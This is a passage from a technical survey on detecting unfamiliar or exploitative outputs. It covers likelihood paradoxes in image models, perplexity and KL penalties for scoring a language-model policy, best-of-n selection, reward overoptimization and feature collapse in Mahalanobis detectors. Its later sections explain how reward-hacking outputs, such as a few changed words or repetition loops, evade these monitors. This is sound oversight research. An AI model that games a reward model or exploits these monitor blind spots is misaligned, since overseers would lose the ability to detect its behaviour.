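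Lu and colleagues tested how much the likelihood ranking depends on the training data by retraining models on a single image, the one to which the original models had assigned the lowest likelihood. Glow still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images much as before, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 at two points in training. Even an untrained Glow model had a correlation of 0.48, so the design of the flow contributes to the ranking. But the effect is not specific to flows. After training on the same image, iGPT, which predicts pixels much as a language model predicts words, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with its original ranking, compared with 0.03 before any training. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13, and seemed to assign higher likelihoods to images that resembled its training image in color and texture. The Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted has no layers, but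 it learns correlations between pixels. A general reliance on low-level statistics therefore fits the evidence better than a fault in one design.

### Whether a perfect model would also fail

Zhang and colleagues, who proved that no detector works against every unfamiliar distribution, attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error. No photograph in CIFAR-10 is also a picture of a house number, which is what SVHN contains. If the two distributions do not overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN images zero density, so a high density there must be a mistake. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this, even though their own explanation applies to a perfect model. Without overlap, the KL divergence from SVHN to a perfect model would be infinite and the average log likelihood of SVHN images would be minus infinity, which nobody has observed.

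Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt the premise. The slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset makes the distributions overlap, because it gives every possible image some density. They then argue that a perfect model would not be enough, since density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If a reversible map f changes the coordinates, the new density is

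p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Suppose a sensor measures brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and every level is equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere. If the sensor stores the square of the brightness instead, a reading of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and has a density of 5, while a reading of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and has a density of 0.56. The scenes are the same, but the second reading now looks less familiar. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can give each point any chosen density, as long as the chosen densities all stay above some positive minimum. Another change of coordinates makes the density uniform, and then neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can single out any point.

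This proof only shows what is possible. Images are usually stored as pixel values, which were chosen neither to mislead a detector nor to make density a good measure of familiarity. The proof does not apply directly to discrete data like text, but Le Lan and Dinh expect similar trouble there from arbitrary choices such as how to divide text into tokens.

Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the distributions probably do not overlap, but reject poor fit as the explanation. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples a lower likelihood than it gave MNIST digits. Estimation error cannot explain this, because a model perfectly fits the distribution of its own samples. Likelihood can therefore fail even with a perfect model of some distribution, though this does not show whether a perfect model of the real clothing pictures would fail too.

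Kamkari and colleagues' own explanation is geometric. Images that vary in few independent ways lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and the number of independent directions along the surface at a given image is its local intrinsic dimension. A model can produce a very high density near such a surface by concentrating a tiny amount of probability tightly around it. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar Gaussian has a large standard deviation σ in two directions and a very small standard deviation ε in the third. The unfamiliar one has standard deviation σ in only one direction and ε in the other two, and its total probability is δ. The unfamiliar center has the higher density whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the unfamiliar center is 10 times as dense as the familiar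 one, but only one sample in a million comes from the unfamiliar Gaussian.

The geometry also explains the direction of the effect. To give a high density to data that vary in many directions, a model would have to assign them a lot of total probability. It would then generate such images, but it does not.

This example suggests that the two sides are closer than they may appear. If the unfamiliar Gaussian should not be there, it is an estimation error, as Zhang and colleagues would say. But removing it would raise the average log likelihood of the reference data by only about a millionth of a nat, so training would do almost nothing to remove it. A developer could not rule out such an error by checking how well the model fits the reference data.

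The explanations based on typical sets, entropy and coordinates allow for some overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data, while the geometric explanation and the one based on estimation error assume there is none. This disagreement is unresolved, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it for finite samples of images with thousands of dimensions.

### Repairs and where they fail

Unfamiliar data can be too probable as well as too improbable, so the typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 flags both. It compares the average of −log p over a batch of new images with the average over the training data. To set the threshold, developers draw many batches from familiar images held out of training and measure how large a difference arises by chance. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, compared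 with about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

A typicality test cannot detect unfamiliar data whose likelihoods are similar to those of familiar data. Glow trained on CelebA gave almost the same distribution of likelihoods to faces and to CIFAR-10 images, so the test would not separate them even with large batches. With PixelCNN trained on the clothing images in FashionMNIST, the test flagged 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. This was less than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake. With a VAE trained on the same clothing images, it flagged every batch of letters, so whether the test works depends on the model as well as the data.

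Single images are even harder to test. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) applied the test to individual images with a flow-matching model, a newer kind of flow that gradually turns noise into an image. The images the test marked as least familiar were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which are in the reference distribution but have unusually high likelihoods.

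Likelihood ratios tackle the problem of simple data more directly. The score is log [p(x)/r(x)], where r is the density of a reference model that captures what images in general have in common. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained such a model on randomly altered copies of the familiar data. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that entropy cancels as well. On average, the ratio equals

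KL(new data ‖ r) − KL(new data ‖ p).

But choosing r now requires guessing what unfamiliar data will look like. Suppose p is the standard Gaussian again and r is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. In each dimension, the log ratio averages 0.81 for the reference data and −0.32 for data with standard deviation 0.5, so it easily detects the narrower data. For data with standard deviation 2, it averages 5.3, so data that plain likelihood would have caught look far more familiar than the reference data.

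Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity with a file compressor instead of the reference model. Their novelty score is the negative log likelihood minus the compressed size, both in bits per dimension, which reduces the advantage simple images get from being easy to predict. Developers need a compressor that suits their data, but not a second generative model.

Kamkari and colleagues' dual threshold follows from their geometric explanation. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. The table gives AUROCs for these scores, with the reference dataset listed first in each pair.

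| Score | Tested by | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood ratio | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Complexity correction | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Dual threshold | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 |
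| Typicality, single images | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.954 |
| Complexity correction | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.729 |

The last column shows a pair of datasets on which likelihood already works. Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections make detection worse there, as the Gaussian example would suggest. Kamkari and colleagues note that researchers often leave such easy pairs out of their comparisons, but a developer who doesn't know whether exploits will be simpler or more complex than the reference data needs to consider them.

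The same correction can also perform very differently with different models. With CelebA as the reference data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, Wang and colleagues' version of the complexity correction reached an AUROC of 1.00 with PixelCNN++. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.077 with their flow-matching model, worse than the 0.179 they got from likelihood alone.

The dual threshold does best in the table, but its scores are somewhat inflated. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false positive rate, and Kamkari and colleagues compute AUROC using the pair that catches the most unfamiliar images. Someone without examples of those images would not know which pair to choose. Bomatter and colleagues add that estimating the dimension takes too much computation for modern flow-matching models, because it requires the full matrix of derivatives between noise and image.

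A detector may succeed on these pairs without recognizing what an image depicts. Wang and colleagues used a linear model to predict each pixel value from earlier ones, subtracted the predictions, and checked whether the remainders were still correlated. This simple test had an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.99 for CelebA against SVHN. Differences in texture are enough to tell these datasets apart, so a repair could do well by correcting for texture alone.

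### Newer generative models

Generative models have improved greatly since Glow, but the preference for simple images persists. Lu and colleagues found it in iGPT and in a diffusion model. Both tended to rank simpler CIFAR-10 images as more probable, and their rankings had correlations of 0.73 and 0.76 with a ranking by JPEG size. Lu and colleagues also derived density estimates from I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that learn image features but do not generate images. I-JEPA showed the same preference. DINOv2 showed it on the larger photographs of ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the small images had to be enlarged so much.

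*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026) reports the same bias in rectified flow, a form of flow matching used in recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3. In its CIFAR-10 examples, the images with the highest likelihoods are visibly plainer than those with the lowest.

Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds of alteration to CIFAR-10 images and tested whether likelihood under their flow-matching model could detect the changes. It detected added Gaussian noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Blurring an image makes it more probable because it removes detail.

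Their alternative tests the noise that a flow produces when it runs backwards on an image, without using the likelihood. If the image is familiar, the 3,072 noise values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a single image supplies enough values to test this. One statistic compares the spread of the values with the normal curve, and another measures repeating patterns among them. The novelty score uses whichever result is more unusual compared with familiar images. The AUROC was 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.986 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Over the 19 alterations it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood.

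The method has familiar weaknesses. Its AUROC was only 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. It also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds as out-of-distribution, because the model fails to turn these areas into normal-looking noise.

A better model might not solve this. Many different maps turn the same images into perfect Gaussian noise, and Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution. A flawless flow could therefore assign ordinary-looking noise to an unfamiliar image. The test depends on which map a network happens to learn, so developers would have to validate it again for each new model.

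## Applying likelihood scores to a language model's outputs

A language model already computes a probability for every token it reads or writes, so developers can score a policy's outputs by likelihood without training a separate generative model. But as with images, an unusual output can be more probable than an ordinary one. Suppose a model writes 200 letters, each an A with probability 0.6 or a B with probability 0.4. A string of 200 As has a log probability of −102 nats, while a typical mixed string has one of about −135. The string of As is about e^32 times as probable as a typical string, but the model will almost never write it.

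### Perplexity and the KL penalty

Perplexity is the usual likelihood score for text. For a response y of T tokens to a prompt x, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where p is the reference model, here usually the SFT model, and y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The detector flags responses with high perplexity. It averages over tokens because every extra token lowers the total probability. At 1 nat per token, a 10-token refusal is e^190 times as probable as a 200-token answer, but both have a perplexity of 2.7.

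The KL penalty uses the same probabilities. The log ratio that it multiplies by β is a sum over tokens,

log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = Σ [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

and its average over the policy's responses, the KL divergence, splits in two:

KL = (average of −log π₀) − (entropy of the policy).

Perplexity and the KL divergence both use the average of −log π₀, which perplexity divides by length. Both scores therefore depend on how improbable the text is under the SFT model. The KL divergence also subtracts the policy's entropy, so it avoids the error that makes predictable images look familiar.

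Likelihood ratios for images required a guess about what unfamiliar data would look like. With a language model, the policy is an exact model of the new data, so no guess is necessary. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score is better than the likelihood ratio between the policy and the SFT model at telling which of them wrote a given response. The lemma does not show whether the ratio also identifies responses that the reward model misjudges.

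A likelihood ratio can also help when there is no policy to compare with. Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the ratio between a text's likelihoods under a fine-tuned language model and under the original pretrained model, reasoning that the pretrained model already contains some information about most kinds of text. The ratio was effective at detecting near and far shifts, spam, and questions outside a question-answering system's subject.

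### Repetitive text

Repetition is the clearest case of the likelihood paradox in text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation produces degenerate text, which often repeats endlessly. The paper proposed sampling instead from the smallest set of tokens that together hold most of the probability, a method now called top-p sampling.

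Newer models still assign high probability to repetition. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times and measured the probability that eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, assigned to another copy. The probability of continuing passed 0.9 within a few repetitions. After 200, the median log-odds exceeded 6.5 on ten of the eleven models, a probability above 0.998. Loops are uncommon in leading commercial services, though *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in the coding tool Cursor.

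Suppose an output repeats a 10-token sentence 20 times, with a negative log probability of 3 nats per token the first time, 1 nat the second time, and 0.05 nats in each of the other 18 copies. The 200 tokens add up to 30 + 10 + 9 = 49 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.3. An ordinary answer at 1 nat per token has a perplexity of 2.7, so the loop looks more familiar. The KL divergence would reveal the loop if the policy writes it every time, because the policy's entropy is then zero and the divergence is 49 nats.

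The high probability a model assigns to tokens late in a loop may be accurate, since text that has already repeated itself 20 times usually does go on repeating. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment on an artificial graph-reasoning task in which one training example in a thousand looped indefinitely. Once a model trained on this mixture had started to loop, it became ever more likely to continue, whereas without the looping examples the probability stayed roughly constant. The start of the loop is improbable, but the long run of predictable tokens that follows dilutes it in the average.

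Lu and colleagues say that language models, like the image models they studied, generally assign higher likelihood to simpler data, but all the experiments they report use images. Language models do assign high likelihood to repetitive text, but this supports the claim for only one kind of simple text.

### Tests on summaries, translations and other text

Ren, Luo and colleagues ran the main early test of perplexity as a novelty score for generated text in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), using models that are small by current standards. They fine-tuned the summarizer PEGASUS on BBC articles, then gave it articles from other publishers (near shifts) and forum posts and chat dialogues (far shifts). They also trained an English-to-French translation model and tested it on other kinds of text. In both tasks, they checked whether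 they could detect unfamiliar inputs from the perplexity of the model's output. For comparison, they measured how far the output's embedding was from those of the reference data, relative to its distance from a broad background dataset.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated much of this with newly trained models. The table gives AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar data | Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | Embedding distance, Ren and colleagues | Perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
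|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 | 0.417 |
| Summaries: 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 | 0.529 |
| Summaries: Reddit posts | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.826 |
| Summaries: chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 | 0.779 |
| Translations: computing | 0.343 | 0.951 | 0.913 |
| Translations: film and TV subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 | 0.913 |
| Translations: law | 0.392 | 0.355 | 0.451 |

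Perplexity detected the far shifts in summarization fairly well but did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries tended to have lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can easily have low perplexity. Embedding distance worked much better, except on legal texts, which shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set.

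The two papers report sharply different results for perplexity on computing texts and subtitles, although both teams trained the same type of model on the same dataset. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps with a different optimizer. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation because the source sentence leaves little choice of wording, so high perplexity means the model is struggling. But this can't explain why perplexity failed earlier on the same task. A developer would therefore have to test perplexity again for each new model.

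Perplexity also became a worse guide to quality as the data shifted. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries (Kendall's τ, with the sign reversed so that higher is better) fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Across all the rated summaries, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for embedding distance, and 0.415 for a simple combination of the two. A developer who has both scores therefore has reason to keep perplexity.

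In these tests the model scored its own output, so low perplexity mostly meant confidence. A monitor beside a reward model scores the policy's text with a different model. Hofmann and colleagues came closer to this setup when they used Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a text collection called the Pile, to score documents written by people. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 on tweets, 0.86 on clinical notes and 0.48 on companies' annual reports. The low score on annual reports may be due to their formulaic writing. Averaged over five datasets, perplexity scored 0.78 and Mahalanobis distance 0.68, so embedding distance is not always the better choice. Their own method, which learns which tokens to weight, averaged 0.87. They leave tests on large language models to future work.

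The evidence from larger models is less direct. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements under the open model OLMo correlated strongly with how often their word sequences occurred in its pretraining data. Perplexity tracks familiar wording, but conspicuous changes of style can raise it only modestly. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that full answers avoiding commas or the word "the" had only 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers under a Llama base model and 1.51 times under a Mistral one.

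The choice of reference data can also reverse the score. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo give machine-written text lower perplexity than human text, so detectors of AI writing treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. If a developer uses human answers as reference data, the policy's answers might therefore have lower perplexity than the reference answers.

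### Two telling tokens in 200

Averaging log ratios over tokens can hide large changes to a few words, just as it hid the novelty of the invented citation in an earlier example. Suppose a policy changes "may" to "will" and "some" to "all" in a 200-token answer about a medical treatment. Each new word has a log ratio of 6 nats, meaning that the policy assigns it about 400 times the probability that the SFT model does, and every other token has a log ratio of zero. The total is 12 nats, or 0.06 per token. A slight change in tone that made every token 6% more probable would give the same average.

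The total is not much clearer once the other tokens' log ratios vary. If these are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, their sum has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so an extra 12 nats would not stand out. The largest log ratio would stand out, because 6 nats is 12 standard deviations for a single token. Developers can therefore learn more by recording each token's ratio than only the average.

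The penalty may not prevent the change either. With β at 0.05, the two words reduce the reward by 0.6. If the reward model scores the more confident answer 1 point too high, the policy still gains by using those words.

### Selecting among the SFT model's own responses

An exploit need not contain any improbable tokens at all. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n responses from the SFT model and keep the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the resulting KL divergence is at most

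log n − (n − 1)/n.

For the best of 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.016 nats per token, about a quarter of the average in the example with two changed words.

The SFT model generated all of these responses. Suppose 1% of its responses are exploits, and they outscore all the others. A set of 64 samples contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^64, so if the highest-scoring sample is selected from each set, about 47% of the selected responses will be exploits. Scoring outputs one at a time by perplexity gives little sign of the increase, as with the invented citations that the SFT model already wrote occasionally.

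Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, can greatly overstate the divergence. If only two responses are possible and both are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the samples, as with most long answers. For short answers, a developer who relies on the formula may think the policy has moved further than it has.

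### When a KL limit fails to protect quality

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does something similar to this selection. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

so it reweights the SFT model's responses according to their reward. With β at 0.5, overrating a response by 2 points makes it e^4, or 55, times as probable relative to an equally good response that the reward model scores correctly.

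How much harm this does depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the SFT model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the SFT model. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality is light-tailed, such policies are hardly better than the SFT model.

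The proof uses a policy that makes extremely overrated responses slightly more common. If the SFT model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, raising the share of responses with rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds at least about 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, at only 0.0003 nats. With the exponential tail e^(−t), both changes would require about 10 nats, because the SFT model would produce such rewards so rarely that making them even slightly common requires a large departure from it.

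Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring random token sequences and text from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A stronger search might find worse cases.

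Independence is the assumption less likely to hold. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality, yet optimization does not improve quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large random errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Almost all the responses with the highest rewards are then mediocre ones that the reward model overrates, so the average quality of these top-scoring responses approaches that of an unselected response. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between errors and quality explains why overoptimization occurs even with light-tailed rewards.

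### Chi-squared divergence and the case for KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that reacts more strongly to rare but extreme departures. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the policy's average of π/π₀ − 1. They prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ reward gain / σ_reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where r is the correlation between reward and true quality on the SFT model's outputs, and the σs are their standard deviations there. If the expression in brackets is positive, the policy must be better than the SFT model.

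In the earlier example, where tables went from 1% of responses to half, the KL divergence is 1.6 nats and χ² is about 24. With a correlation of 0.9, the average reward has to rise by more than 2.1 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement.

The penalties differ most for rare responses. If one response in a thousand has a log ratio of 12 nats, it adds 0.012 to the KL divergence and 163 to χ². In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the policy moved to more extreme errors, whereas χ² would rise from 100,000 to 100 million.

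The chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty in the language-model experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a small reward model and used a larger one as the measure of true quality. The SFT model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Chi-squared worked over a wider range of penalty strengths, which matters because developers normally have no measure of true quality to help them choose the strength.

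These results also support using KL. It prevented most of the damage, and it takes little extra computation because training already needs both models' probabilities for the penalty. A large value is a dependable sign that the policy has moved away from the SFT model. A very small value is also informative, because the share of any kind of output can differ between the two models by at most √(KL/2). That limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but it reaches 100 points at 2 nats and no longer rules out any change.

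For agents that act over many steps, comparing a trained policy with the original one decision by decision can miss the consequences of small differences. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each decision stayed close to the original policy's, but the trained policy tended to give slightly less insulin, and the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. With a penalty on KL divergence between individual decisions, the trained policy did slightly worse on the true objective than the original. It did much better when the penalty was on divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produced over time. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot's single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models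 that use tools or hold long conversations.

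## Scoring by distance between features, and how feature collapse defeats it

Likelihood scores depend on how predictable the wording is, so they can miss a change in content that leaves the wording ordinary. Feature-distance scores compare embeddings instead, and they worked much better in most of the earlier tests on summaries and translations. But training often removes some of the differences between inputs from their embeddings, and feature-distance scores can't detect those differences.

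### Mahalanobis distance

The usual feature-distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. Developers run the reference data through a network, record the embeddings, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A new output with embedding z then gets the score

d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between the output and the mean. Many papers leave out the square root, which does not change the ranking.

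Suppose an embedding has two features, one for how confident an answer sounds and one for how much evidence it gives. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference data. Answers that sound confident usually give more evidence, so the features have a correlation of 0.8.

| Answer | Confidence | Evidence | Distance, both features | Distance, confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
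| Confident, with good evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Tentative, with little evidence | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.11 | 2.00 |
| Confident, with little evidence | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.74 | 1.50 |

Neither feature of the last answer is unusual by itself, but the combination is. If the reference embeddings are Gaussian, only about one in 77,000 scores that high. The score is high because it divides the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction. The variance is 1.8 in the direction where confidence and evidence rise together, but only 0.2 where one rises as the other falls. Both confident answers are at a squared Euclidean distance of 4.5 from the mean. Dividing by 1.8 gives 2.5 for the well-supported answer, and dividing by 0.2 gives 22.5 for the unsupported one.

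If the network does not record evidence, the unsupported answer gets the same score as the well-supported one, and a lower score than the harmless tentative answer. No threshold can then separate the two confident answers, and more reference data would not help.

A classifier's embeddings usually form one cluster for each class. The standard method calculates a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix for all of them, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean. This treats each class as a Gaussian with the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that real embeddings often violate this assumption. In one accurate image classifier, the lengths of the embeddings varied much more than they would in a Gaussian, and the detector rated images with short embeddings as familiar whether or not they were. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images,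 it missed 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. It missed 31.3% with a slightly less accurate classifier whose embeddings were closer to Gaussian.

Black or single-color images often have short embeddings because they activate the network weakly. Feature distance can therefore fail on very simple images, as likelihood does. Müller and Hein divide each embedding by its length before fitting the means and covariance, which improved detection consistently across 44 image classifiers. But normalization cannot restore information missing from the embeddings.

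### How training to separate classes causes collapse

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the term feature collapse for when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same embeddings as familiar ones. Classifier training makes this more likely because the loss depends only on how well the final layer can separate the classes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a network can lower its training loss by relying on a few strong cues and discarding much of the rest of the input.

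A classifier of cats and trucks, for example, can do well by checking for fur. Learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog would not improve its predictions on the training data. Variation among cats can make classification harder, since the final layer has to put them all on the same side of a boundary. Training therefore tends to pull the cats' embeddings together, and a dog, which also has fur, may land among them. A reward model could similarly lose distinctions that do not help predict people's preferences.

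Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

If tight clusters contribute to the problem, a loss that makes them tighter should make detection worse. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* with CenterLoss, which pulls each embedding toward the mean of its class. CenterLoss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC over three unfamiliar datasets from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop in AUROC fits the explanation, but each figure comes from a single training run. Across five runs with CenterLoss, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so chance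 could account for much of the drop. The result is also weaker evidence about distance alone because the detector combined Mahalanobis distance with two other scores and trained on some unfamiliar images.

### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

One way to prevent collapse is to require that inputs that differ have embeddings that differ too. For a network f and any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the two-sided (or bi-Lipschitz) condition is

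K_L · |x₁ − x₂| ≤ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K_U · |x₁ − x₂|,

where both constants are positive. The left side prevents collapse. Dropping the evidence feature from the example turns the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), which are 3 apart, into the same number, so no positive K_L satisfies the condition. The right side still holds with K_U equal to 1, since dropping a feature never increases a distance. Its purpose is to stop tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the embedding, which can make a classifier less robust.

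The most common way to encourage both sides is to combine spectral normalization with residual connections. Spectral normalization rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch any distance. By itself, this only enforces the right side. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, supply the left. If a block computes f(x) = x + g(x), and g shrinks every distance to at most a fraction c of its size, then

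|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≥ (1 − c) · |x₁ − x₂|.

With c at 0.5, each block preserves at least half of every distance, so ten blocks together guarantee only about a thousandth. Classifiers also compress their inputs, and no continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features can satisfy the lower bound on distance for all possible images. In practice, the method makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

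The condition also depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. A photo of a dog may be closer in pixel values to a photo of a cat in the same pose than to a photo of another dog, so a network can preserve pixel distances fairly well and still place the dog near the cats. Choosing a distance for text is no easier. If we count changed words, replacing "may" with "will" in a medical answer is a distance of one, whether or not it makes the answer dangerous.

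Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that the constraint can increase collapse when the upper constant is small. They cite a theorem that a function's outputs concentrate more tightly around their average as this constant gets smaller. But shrinking all the embeddings equally leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because their covariance shrinks too. The theorem therefore matters here only if training shrinks some differences between embeddings more than others. Their alternative method compares each embedding with a learned set of reference vectors, so it doesn't need residual connections.

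### How the remedies performed

Two well-known methods use spectral normalization with residual connections. SNGP replaces the classifier's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DDU, which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keeps an ordinary classifier, fits a Gaussian to each class's embeddings after training, and uses the density under these Gaussians as its score. Mukhoti and colleagues compared both methods with the entropy of an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities and with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs, with CIFAR-10 as the reference data.

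| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one classifier's predictions | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy of an ensemble's predictions | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble with only one network, but on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's, it gained only about 2 points over the simplest score. The table does not show how much of this gain came from spectral normalization. In a separate test on handwritten digits and clothing, the densities overlapped in two older networks and separated better in a residual network with spectral normalization. That comparison also changed the architecture, so it does not isolate the effect of normalization either.

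Postels and colleagues tested how well such scores also separate a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones, using CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. DDU's AUROC was 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the entropy of an ordinary classifier, 0.833 for SNGP and 0.850 for an ensemble. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the network had to label every pixel, DDU's AUROC fell to 0.467, while the entropy of an ordinary network reached 0.854.

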